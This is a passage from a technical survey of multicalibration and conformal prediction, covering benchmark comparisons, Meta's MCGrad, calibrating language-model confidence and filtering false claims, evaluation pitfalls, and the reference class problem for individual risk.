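Multicalibration did not significantly improve the first three models, which were already fairly well calibrated in every group, but it helped the last three a good deal. However, the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave identical results for all six models, including an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. One of the settings tested held back all of the training data, and the selection procedure probably chose it, in which case the algorithm was replacing the models rather than correcting them.

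On three of the other tables, the first three kinds of model gained at most 0.01. On the fifth, a set of mortgage applications called HMDA, they gained 0.03 to 0.07. Hansen and colleagues conclude that multicalibration does not help simple neural networks on tabular data, but HMDA is an exception.

On HMDA, the neural network's worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data was held out for the correction, but its accuracy was then about 2 percentage points lower than with 10%, the most accurate split. Using the same data for training and correction avoids this tradeoff, and on HMDA it worked about as well for most models. On a dataset of credit card defaults, however, reusing the data raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1. A neural network that fits its training data closely makes few errors there, so the correction algorithm has little to learn from.

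Correction was more useful for images and text. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the worst-group error in five of six tests, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer used to detect cancer in tissue images. For a language model used to detect toxic comments, the algorithm reduced the error from 0.06 to 0.043, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six tests and has no settings to tune, whereas the multicalibration algorithms needed a long search for good settings. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying ordinary recalibration, such as isotonic regression, first and checking whether the worst-group error is low enough.

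*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained on incomplete or indirect labels. These models start out less well calibrated, so correction is especially useful for them.

### MCGrad at Meta

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, dispute parts of this picture. Their algorithm, developed at Meta, asks the user for a list of features instead of a list of groups. It repeats one step:

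1. Give the current prediction to a standard learning algorithm as an additional feature.
2. Fit a series of small decision trees that correct the prediction.
3. Stop when another round would no longer reduce the loss on held-out cases.

A tree can split on both age and the current prediction, so it can pick out patients over 60 with a predicted risk between 20% and 30%. Minimising the loss brings the average error close to zero in every region the trees can pick out. However, this changes the predictions, so different patients now fall in the 20% to 30% range, and the algorithm needs another round.

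Older algorithms bin the predictions before every correction, so each bin needs enough cases of its own. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) proves that a method like MCGrad achieves multicalibration with a single rounding at the end, if the trees are flexible enough. This may not reduce the amount of data needed, because more flexible trees take more data to fit.

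Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets with up to 3.2 million cases, starting from a logistic regression. They used an error measure from *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025). For each group, they found the range of predictions with the largest total error and divided that error by the standard deviation expected from chance alone. The multicalibration error is the largest result across the groups. The table shows the average reduction in this error for the groups listed in earlier studies and for a very large collection of automatically generated groups. The second method in the table, from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), also uses small trees but needs a list of groups and runs only once.

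| Method | Listed groups | Generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
| Single tree ensemble | 51% | 12% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 36% | 1% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

MCGrad has a small advantage on the listed groups, which the second and third methods received as input, and a large advantage on unlisted groups. This matters at Meta, where many engineers found it hard to say which groups to protect.

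Tax and colleagues conclude that isotonic regression is not competitive and that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. These findings conflict less with those of Hansen and colleagues than they seem to. Logistic regression is a simple starting model, and some of the improvement may come from adding trees of any kind. The datasets also differ in size. On the two smallest, MEPS and the credit card data, MCGrad reduced the error by only 3% and 4%, and Hansen and colleagues had also found little to gain there. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the error measure grow with the sample, so a miscalibration of fixed size counts ten times as much with 100 times as many cases.

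The results from Meta's own systems are harder to attribute to a weak starting model, because the existing models in 27 live tests were already ensembles of trees, recalibrated with a logistic curve (Platt scaling). MCGrad performed significantly better in 24 of these. On a second platform, it lowered the cross-entropy loss of 89% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 1.4%. In a later round with 65 models, it lowered the loss of 80%, but a tenth of the models got worse by at least 1.75%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and traced most of them to set-up mistakes, such as training and test data from different populations.

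These figures are strong evidence that the correction improves overall predictions, but they do not measure errors within groups. The deployment also shows that multicalibration can be fast enough for wide use. Meta applies MCGrad to hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In a test with 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

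### Unknown mixtures of subpopulations

Multicalibrated probabilities can also help build prediction sets for a population whose composition is unknown. Reweighting the calibration data for the specialist clinic required knowing how its patients differed from the hospital's. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) estimate such differences with a second classifier that predicts each case's subpopulation.

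Suppose there are $K$ subpopulations, with $n_k$ calibration cases from the $k$-th, of which $m_k(q)$ have a score of at most $q$. If $\hat\lambda_k$ is the estimated share of subpopulation $k$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \hat\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

For example, suppose there are 99 stable and 99 variable calibration patients, and a clinic's estimated shares are 40% stable and 60% variable. If a threshold of 14 covers 97 of the stable patients and 80 of the variable ones, the sum is $0.4\times0.97+0.6\times0.80=0.868$, which is too low for 90% coverage. If a threshold of 20 covers all 99 stable patients and 85 of the variable ones, the sum is 0.906, which is enough.

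The method has three versions:

| Source of the weights | Assumption for the coverage theorem |
|---|---|
| The classifier's probabilities for the individual case | The classifier gives the true probabilities, or is multicalibrated on every possible test population |
| The classifier's average probabilities over the whole test set | The classifier is multiaccurate on every possible test population |
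| Similarity between the new case and each calibration case | No theorem |

Wang and colleagues describe multiaccuracy as an easy assumption to satisfy, but here it is very demanding. Let $a$ be the average probability of "stable" that the classifier gives to stable patients, and $b$ the average it gives to variable ones. In a population with a share $\lambda$ of stable patients, exact multiaccuracy requires

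$$\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b=\lambda .$$

If this holds for two different values of $\lambda$, then $a-b=1$, so $a=1$ and $b=0$, which means the classifier must never make a mistake. An imperfect classifier can still come close. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, it would estimate a 60% share of variable patients as 58%, but a 100% share as only 90%.

The version with individual probabilities has a further problem, because its proof assumes that a case is interchangeable with all calibration cases from its subpopulation, even given the classifier's output. This assumption fails if patients who are hard to classify also have blood pressure that is hard to predict.

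In the main image experiment, the subpopulations were 26 broad categories of ImageNet photographs, each containing three kinds of object. Wang and colleagues generated 100 test populations by mixing these categories at random, and set a target coverage of 95%. Ordinary split conformal prediction fell below the target in some populations, while calibrating for the hardest category gave far too much coverage in all of them. The first two versions of the new method stayed close to the target in all 100 populations, almost matching a method that knew the true mixture. The similarity version, which needs no category labels, reached the target in most populations. The researchers adjusted the classifier with a standard recalibration method but did not establish that it was multiaccurate, so the results support the procedure more than the theorem.

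They also used the similarity version to detect false answers from the language model Llama-3-8B. The test populations were mixtures of trivia questions and school mathematics problems. Here, coverage means that the method flags an answer when it is false. On average, both methods flagged close to the target share of false answers, but the share varied less between mixtures with the new method.

### Confidence scores for language models

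Multicalibration can also improve a language model's confidence scores. Each case is a question and the model's answer, the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct, and the predictor is the confidence score. The groups are usually topics. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) forms them in two ways, by clustering questions with similar numerical representations and by asking a language model to invent overlapping categories.

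*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) adds groups based on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A second language model answers yes-or-no questions about this reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or considers several plausible answers. On the topic of computer security, answers with a confidence of 70% to 80% seemed well calibrated overall, with an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%, but accuracy was 50% when the reasoning had considered several answers and 91% when it had not.

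The table shows the mean squared error of the confidence scores on four question sets, for answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
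| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary recalibration, but using both kinds of group reduces the remaining error by another 18% to 26%. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduces the error by 4.5% to 15% and leaves calibration error within topics about the same. On all four question sets, reasoning groups alone made the scores better calibrated within topics than ordinary recalibration did, even though the algorithm had no access to the topics.

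Fedorova and colleagues prove that an additional group can reduce the error only if it helps identify mistakes that the existing groups miss. This helps to explain why groups chosen for fairness sometimes bring little improvement, since a group can be important to protect even if membership in it does little to predict the model's mistakes. The method needs the written reasoning to be statistically related to errors, but the reasoning doesn't have to be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. The method also needs labelled answers to the kind of question people will use it on, and each predictor worked best on its own question set.

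### Removing doubtful claims

Because a long answer can be partly right, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, split each response into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and remove those below a threshold. Each case is a prompt with its response, and it counts as covered if the remaining text contains no false claims, or no more than a permitted number. Groups can be based on topic, question source, or any other features of the prompt and response.

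Suppose a response has four claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the third is false. The filter has to remove every claim scored 0.6 or lower, including the true claim at 0.5, so the response's conformity score is 0.6. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto used one threshold for all prompts. Cherian and colleagues fit a threshold that depends on the features. They include the new case in the fit, as Gibbs and colleagues do for prediction sets.

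A test of the filter used 8,516 short biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo and allowed up to three false claims in each. With a single threshold, coverage depended on how many people had viewed the person's Wikipedia page. With the new method, coverage was close to the target for both famous and obscure people. The new method kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure people, for whom GPT-3.5-Turbo was less reliable.

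On medical questions, the filter kept only 24% of claims on average when it guaranteed a 90% probability of no false claims. Learning a better confidence score from the data raised this to 39%. For a question about how often people need the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer.

Cherian and colleagues therefore also let the guarantee vary. The user asks to keep at least 70% of the claims, and the method reports the probability that the remaining text is free of errors. For the shingles answer, this probability was 63%, and almost all of the text remained. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well. The theorem can guarantee this match within each group and range of reported probabilities. This guarantee resembles multicalibration but holds on average over calibration samples.

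GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The truth labels are a more lasting concern because, for the medical questions, a language model judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and other language models had written many of the reference answers. The guarantee therefore applies to agreement with these labels, even where they are wrong.

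*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrates the filter separately in each group and focuses on keeping more true claims. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) applies the weighted coverage condition to repeated sampling from a model.

### How evaluations can mislead

The worst result among many small groups will usually look bad by chance, even if the method works equally well in all of them. If a method has exactly 90% coverage in each of 20 separate groups and is tested on 100 cases per group, the lowest measured coverage will typically be about 84%. With 1,000 such groups, it will be about 79%. Calibration errors have the same problem, and sorting predictions into bins makes it worse because each bin holds fewer cases. In MEPS, a group with 0.5% of the cases has about 55 members,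 or an average of five to six per bin if there are ten bins. An evaluation should therefore report the number of cases in each group and compare the worst result with what chance would produce. The standardised error that Tax and colleagues use compares each group's error with chance, but it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the error. In their example, two models are both miscalibrated by 0.05, which is 20 standard deviations for one and two for the other.

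The choice of error measure can also change the conclusion in small samples. Hansen and colleagues found that the game-based algorithm reduced the worst-group error for decision trees on MEPS from 0.261 to 0.156 when they measured it with bins, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 when they used the smoothed measure.

Coverage figures mean little without the size of the sets. Language-model results need a similar check, because a filter that deletes the whole response never leaves a false claim, and a detector that flags every answer catches all the false ones. Wang and colleagues' image results show that their method avoids excess coverage, but a reader would also need the average number of labels per set to judge how useful the sets are. Their language-model test also leaves out the share of correct answers that the method flags by mistake.

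Groups chosen after seeing the results can make any method look bad. Hansen and colleagues point out that a model is not calibrated on the group of cases it gets wrong. Similarly, any 90% prediction set has 0% coverage among the cases it misses. The problem is harder to notice when a researcher searches through hundreds of combinations of age, sex and diagnosis and reports the worst. Reporting only the groups in which a method did well is the opposite error. To avoid relying on one list of groups, Hansen and colleagues repeated their tabular experiments with a second list and reached largely the same conclusions. Searching for problem groups is still worthwhile if the researcher then measures the error on cases not used in the search.

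## What the guarantees say about one individual

A patient belongs to many groups at once, and the groups usually have different event rates. Suppose a hospital counts how many of 1,000 past patients returned within three months of going home:

| | Nonsmokers | Smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 25 of 250 | 125 of 250 | 150 of 500 |
| 65 and over | 75 of 250 | 175 of 250 | 250 of 500 |
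| Total | 100 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 400 of 1,000 |

Suppose we want the probability that a new patient, a 70-year-old nonsmoker, will return. The return rate is 50% among older patients, 20% among nonsmokers and 40% among all patients. Each figure is correct, and the new patient belongs to all three groups.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces it to John Venn and to Hans Reichenbach, who named it. Venn observed in the nineteenth century that everyone has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the 70-year-old nonsmoker, that would be the 250 older nonsmokers, with a rate of 30%. But a hospital may know hundreds of things about a patient. If it uses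 all of them, the class contains only that patient, whose outcome is still unknown, so it has to choose which ones to use.

The choice of category can matter a great deal to the person. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, presumes that the number came from data about women with a particular genetic mutation, and notes that other doctors may use other categories.

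Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions, not only, as people often assume, the theory that equates probabilities with frequencies. For example, someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which evidence to base that belief on. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) makes a similar point about medicine, in reply to a proposal that doctors interpret risks as degrees of belief.

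Hájek separates the metaphysical problem of what the patient's probability really is from the epistemological problem of which probability should guide a decision. The metaphysical problem disappears if all probabilities are conditional, because 20% given smoking status does not contradict 30% given smoking status and age. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

### One prediction for many groups

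Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, distinguishes two ways of relating groups to individuals. One starts from a group's frequency and applies it to a member. The other starts from a number for each person and checks whether these numbers have the right averages in groups. Multicalibration takes the second approach, and one can argue as follows that it solves the reference class problem:

1. If people have true probabilities, the average of these in any group is the group's expected event rate.
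2. A sample can measure this rate in any group with enough members.
3. A predictor whose average clearly differs from the measured rate in some group is therefore wrong.
4. A multicalibrated predictor passes this check in every listed group, and also among members who share a prediction.
5. Nobody then has to choose one class for a patient, because a single number is consistent with the data for all the listed ones.
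6. That number is the patient's probability.

The first premise is simple arithmetic. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) describes a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, and adds that these individual risks need not be observable. The second premise requires past patients to resemble future ones, and excludes small groups. The third then follows, and the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues makes the fourth achievable.

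The fifth step is possible because 50% and 20% are group averages, which the prediction for an individual doesn't have to equal. Suppose a predictor gives each kind of patient its own rate: 10% for younger nonsmokers, 50% for younger smokers, 30% for older nonsmokers and 70% for older smokers. Its average is then 50% for older patients and 20% for nonsmokers. The older nonsmoker's 30% fits both averages because older smokers have higher predictions and younger nonsmokers have lower ones. The group rates seemed to conflict only because we applied each of them to every member of its group.

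The argument fails at the sixth step. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God chose half of all days at random before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Nobody can distinguish these worlds using records of rain, so nobody can learn from the records whether tomorrow's probability is 1/2, 0 or 1. Perfect calibration on every group, including groups of one, would determine the individual probabilities, but no realistic sample can test for it.

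Multicalibration does not guarantee a unique prediction. Suppose the hospital lists only women and men as groups, and the rates in the table are the same for both. An age predictor gives everyone under 65 a probability of 30% and everyone else 50%. A smoking predictor gives nonsmokers 20% and smokers 60%. Both are perfectly multicalibrated on the listed groups, but the older nonsmoker gets 50% from the first and 20% from the second, so the hospital has to choose between predictors instead of between reference classes.

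### Reconciling two predictors

Roth and colleagues show that such a disagreement can be used to improve the predictors. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Find the people whose two predictions differ by more than $\Delta$. Stop if they make up less than a share $r$ of the population.
2. Divide them into two sets, according to which predictor gives the higher number.
3. In each set, compare both predictors' averages with the event rate.
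4. Find the predictor and set with the largest product of the set's share and the squared error. Correct that predictor by adding the error to its predictions in that set, and return to step 1.

With $\Delta=0.2$ and $r=0.05$, the hospital gets these results:

| | Younger nonsmokers | Younger smokers | Older nonsmokers | Older smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 10% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
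| Smoking predictor | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Age predictor | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Age predictor, corrected | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

The predictors differ by more than 20 points for older nonsmokers and younger smokers. Among older nonsmokers, the age predictor is 20 points too high and the smoking predictor is 10 points too low. The age predictor has the larger error, so the procedure corrects it. The same happens for younger smokers, in the opposite direction. After these corrections, the predictors never differ by more than 10 points, and the procedure stops.

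At least one predictor must be wrong in each set because their averages there differ by more than $\Delta$, and no event rate is within $\Delta/2$ of both. If people with conflicting predictions make up at least a share $r$ of the population, one of the two sets has a share of at least $r/2$. As with multiaccuracy, correcting an average lowers the mean squared error by the set's share times the squared error, which here is at least

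$$\frac r2\Big(\frac\Delta2\Big)^2=\frac{r\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The procedure must therefore end. Roth and colleagues round each correction, which reduces the gain by at most half. If the predictors start with mean squared errors $B_1$ and $B_2$, the procedure makes at most $16(B_1+B_2)/(r\Delta^2)$ corrections.

Two people who accept the same data therefore cannot justify keeping predictors that disagree widely. Developers still often find several equally accurate models with conflicting predictions. Roth and colleagues explain that this happens because developers usually search within one type of model, such as small decision trees, and a corrected predictor may not belong to that type.

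The procedure needs a sample that neither predictor was trained on. The required sample size is of order $1/(r^3\Delta^2)$ and doesn't depend on the number of features or the complexity of the predictors. For $r=0.05$ and $\Delta=0.1$, this is 800,000 examples. By comparison, measuring one event rate to within $\Delta$ in a group of share $r$ takes on the order of 2,000. A variant that makes a separate correction for each pair of predicted values needs on the order of $1/(r\Delta^4)$, or 200,000. These figures omit constants and logarithms.

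Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. If the hospital lowers $\Delta$ to 0.05, the age predictor becomes identical to the smoking predictor. Both then assign an older smoker a 60% risk, although 70% of such patients return. Every correction made the age predictor more accurate, but the procedure cannot find errors that both predictors share.

Roth and colleagues suggest that if the two predictors still disagree about a person, an expert panel could review the case or the person could receive the more favourable prediction, since there will be few such cases. This is a sensible use of the result, but it doesn't help the older smokers, because both predictors give them the same wrong number.

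### Outcome indistinguishability

Since outcomes cannot reveal individual probabilities, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose a different standard for a predictor $f$. Pick a person at random and simulate an outcome $\tilde Y$, which is 1 with probability $f(X)$ and 0 otherwise. The predictor meets the standard if no test in a chosen class can tell simulated outcomes from real ones:

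$$\Big|\,\mathbb P\big(A(X,Y)=1\big)-\mathbb P\big(A(X,\tilde Y)=1\big)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every test } A .$$

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patient files with outcomes and has to work out whether those outcomes are real or simulated. The standard has four levels, depending on what else the board may see.

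| What the board can use | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Files and outcomes | Essentially multiaccuracy |
| Also the prediction for each patient in the files | Essentially multicalibration |
| Also predictions for any other patient it asks about | Stronger than multicalibration |
| Also the program's code | Strongest |

To see the connection with multiaccuracy, consider a test that outputs 1 if the patient belongs to group $G$ and survives. The probabilities of this result for real and simulated outcomes differ by

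$$\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{X\in G\}\,(p^*(X)-f(X))\big]\Big| ,$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability. This is the quantity that multiaccuracy limits. A test that also sees the prediction can check only those patients with $f(X)=v$, which gives multicalibration.

The two stronger levels can require far more complicated predictors. At the first two levels, a predictor's size need only grow in proportion to the size of the tests and to $1/\varepsilon^2$. At the third, the known construction produces a predictor whose size grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$, and Dwork and colleagues prove that rapid growth is unavoidable if a well-studied counting problem on networks is as hard as it seems. They conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, should be able to query the algorithm on cases they choose, because past predictions alone allow only much weaker tests.

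A predictor can pass every test and still give everyone the wrong probability. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no feasible computation on their files can tell the two groups apart. A prediction of 1/2 for each patient then passes, although every true probability is 0 or 1. A doctor with the same files and computers still has no better prediction than 1/2, but a new blood test could make it a poor one.

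### What the guarantee leaves out

Hu mainly argues against the common claim that a score "means the same thing" for members of different groups if it is calibrated within them. The age predictor is calibrated for women and for men, so on average its 50% means the same for an older woman as for an older man. But 30% of older nonsmokers return and 70% of older smokers do. Why should the score's meaning depend on a patient's sex and not on whether the patient smokes? Requiring calibration in every group would not solve this, because an imperfect predictor is never calibrated on the group of people it gets wrong.

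Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid that extreme by limiting the list to groups that a feasible computation can identify. The claim about meaning still fails, because different feasible lists can support different scores for the same patient.

Small groups have little protection even if they are on the list, and reconciliation adds little. In a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population, the averages of two reconciled predictors can differ by up to $r/\gamma+\Delta$. With $r=0.05$ and $\Delta=0.1$, this bound is 20 percentage points for a group containing half the population. For a group of 5%, it exceeds 100 points, the largest difference possible, so it rules nothing out.

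Sometimes the hospital does not know who belongs to a group, because privacy rules restrict the information or nobody collected it. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) replace each missing group $G$ with a proxy $\hat G$ that guesses membership from other features. If the proxy misclassifies a share $e$ of people, and the predictor's mean squared error is $B$, then

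$$\text{error on } G\ \le\ \text{error on } \hat G+\min\big(e,\sqrt{Be}\big).$$

The error here can be either the multiaccuracy error or the multicalibration error, each multiplied by the group's share. The two groups differ only in the people whom the proxy misclassifies, and each of them contributes at most 1 to the error, which gives the term $e$. The term $\sqrt{Be}$ is smaller than $e$ when the predictor is more accurate than the proxy.

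The hospital needs no outcomes for people whose membership it knows. It is enough if someone has a separate dataset with features and membership, from which to build the proxies and measure $e$. The hospital can then make its predictor multicalibrated on the proxy groups, which lowers the bound for the real ones. Bharti and colleagues tried this with decision trees on three tasks:

| Task | Missing information | Bound before correction | Bound after correction |
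|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

On the X-rays, two better models already had bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, and correcting them hardly helped. The bounds also guarantee little for small minorities. Because the error is multiplied by the group's share, a bound of 0.13 allows any error in a group that makes up less than 13% of the population. The proxy for Black women in the income data misclassified 2.7% of people, but for a group that makes up 2.7% of the population, a proxy that classified everyone as a non-member would have the same error rate. Bharti and colleagues also mention that using proxies risks loss of privacy and the reinforcement of discrimination.

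Unrecorded features leave another gap. If a drug affects recovery but no file mentions it, two predictors can both treat patients who take it like everyone else, and comparing the predictors will not reveal the omission. Roth and colleagues reply that one can add whatever is missing, and that their bounds would stay the same even if the features included the position of every molecule in a person's body. The guarantee that two predictors will agree does survive such additions, but a hospital cannot add features it has never measured.

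### Does a person have a probability?

Even a correct rate for a very specific group does not determine the probability for each person in it. If 30% of older nonsmokers return, each of them might have had a 30% probability of returning, or 30% of them might have been certain to return and the rest certain not to.

Some people deny that an individual has a true probability. The results on reconciliation and indistinguishability do not depend on this question, since they allow every true probability to be 0 or 1. Höltgen goes further and argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which simplifies a situation and then calculates a number from the simplified version. Even the usual odds in roulette are calculated this way, by assuming a symmetrical wheel and ignoring everything else. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results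 better than those odds.

In Höltgen's view, we use probabilities to predict how many events will occur, without knowing which ones. A prediction of 30% for each of 250 older nonsmokers is useful to a hospital because the hospital can expect about 75 of them to return. The number's use is less clear for a patient making a single decision about whether to have an operation. That patient will face many other risky decisions, and errors could average out over a lifetime, but nobody has checked the predictions on that set of decisions. The patient still has reason to use the number, because the alternative is usually another prediction based on less evidence.

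### Choosing the groups

If no list of groups is the uniquely correct one, a hospital can choose its list according to the decision it has to make. Höltgen gives a precise reason for doing so. Let $y_i$ be 1 if event $i$ occurs and 0 otherwise, let $p_i$ be its predicted probability, and let $u_i(1)$ and $u_i(0)$ be the value of each outcome to the decision-maker. If the predictions add up to the actual number of events in every set of cases with the same $u_i(1)$, and in every set with the same $u_i(0)$, then

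$$\sum_i\big[y_i u_i(1)+(1-y_i)u_i(0)\big]=\sum_i\big[p_i u_i(1)+(1-p_i)u_i(0)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the total value the decision-maker receives, and the right-hand side is the total the predictions imply. If the predictions for each policy meet this condition, choosing the policy with the highest predicted value also yields the highest actual value.

Predictions that are calibrated overall can still give the wrong total cost when costs differ between groups. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients live alone, and each return visit costs 10 units for them and 1 unit for anyone else. Of the patients who live alone, 100 return, as do 200 of the others. A prediction of 30% for everyone is calibrated, but it implies a cost of $60\times10+240\times1=840$ units, while the actual cost is $100\times10+200\times1=1{,}200$. The hospital should therefore list patients who live alone as a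 group. A hospital that only wants to know how many beds to prepare can leave them out, since the 30% prediction already gives the correct total of 300 returning patients.

Fairness is another reason to list a group. A hospital that uses the predictions to allocate a limited number of home visits must be able to defend those predictions to the patients who receive none. It should therefore list groups whose needs past records may have underestimated, even if their members cost no more to treat.

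The available data also limits the choice. Measuring one group's event rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability takes about 740 members, and measuring it at each of ten equally common predicted values takes about 7,400. A reasonable compromise is to require multicalibration for a few large groups and only accurate average predictions for smaller ones.

The list of groups can also change later. Roth and colleagues describe a "contestable" model, which anyone can challenge by naming a group. The developer checks the group on reserved data and corrects the model if the group is large enough and its average prediction is clearly wrong. With suitable randomisation, the developer can use one reserved dataset to check a number of challenges that grows exponentially with the dataset's size. A patient who thinks the hospital has overlooked some factor can then ask how the predictions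 turned out for past patients who shared it, as long as the files record it and there are enough such patients.
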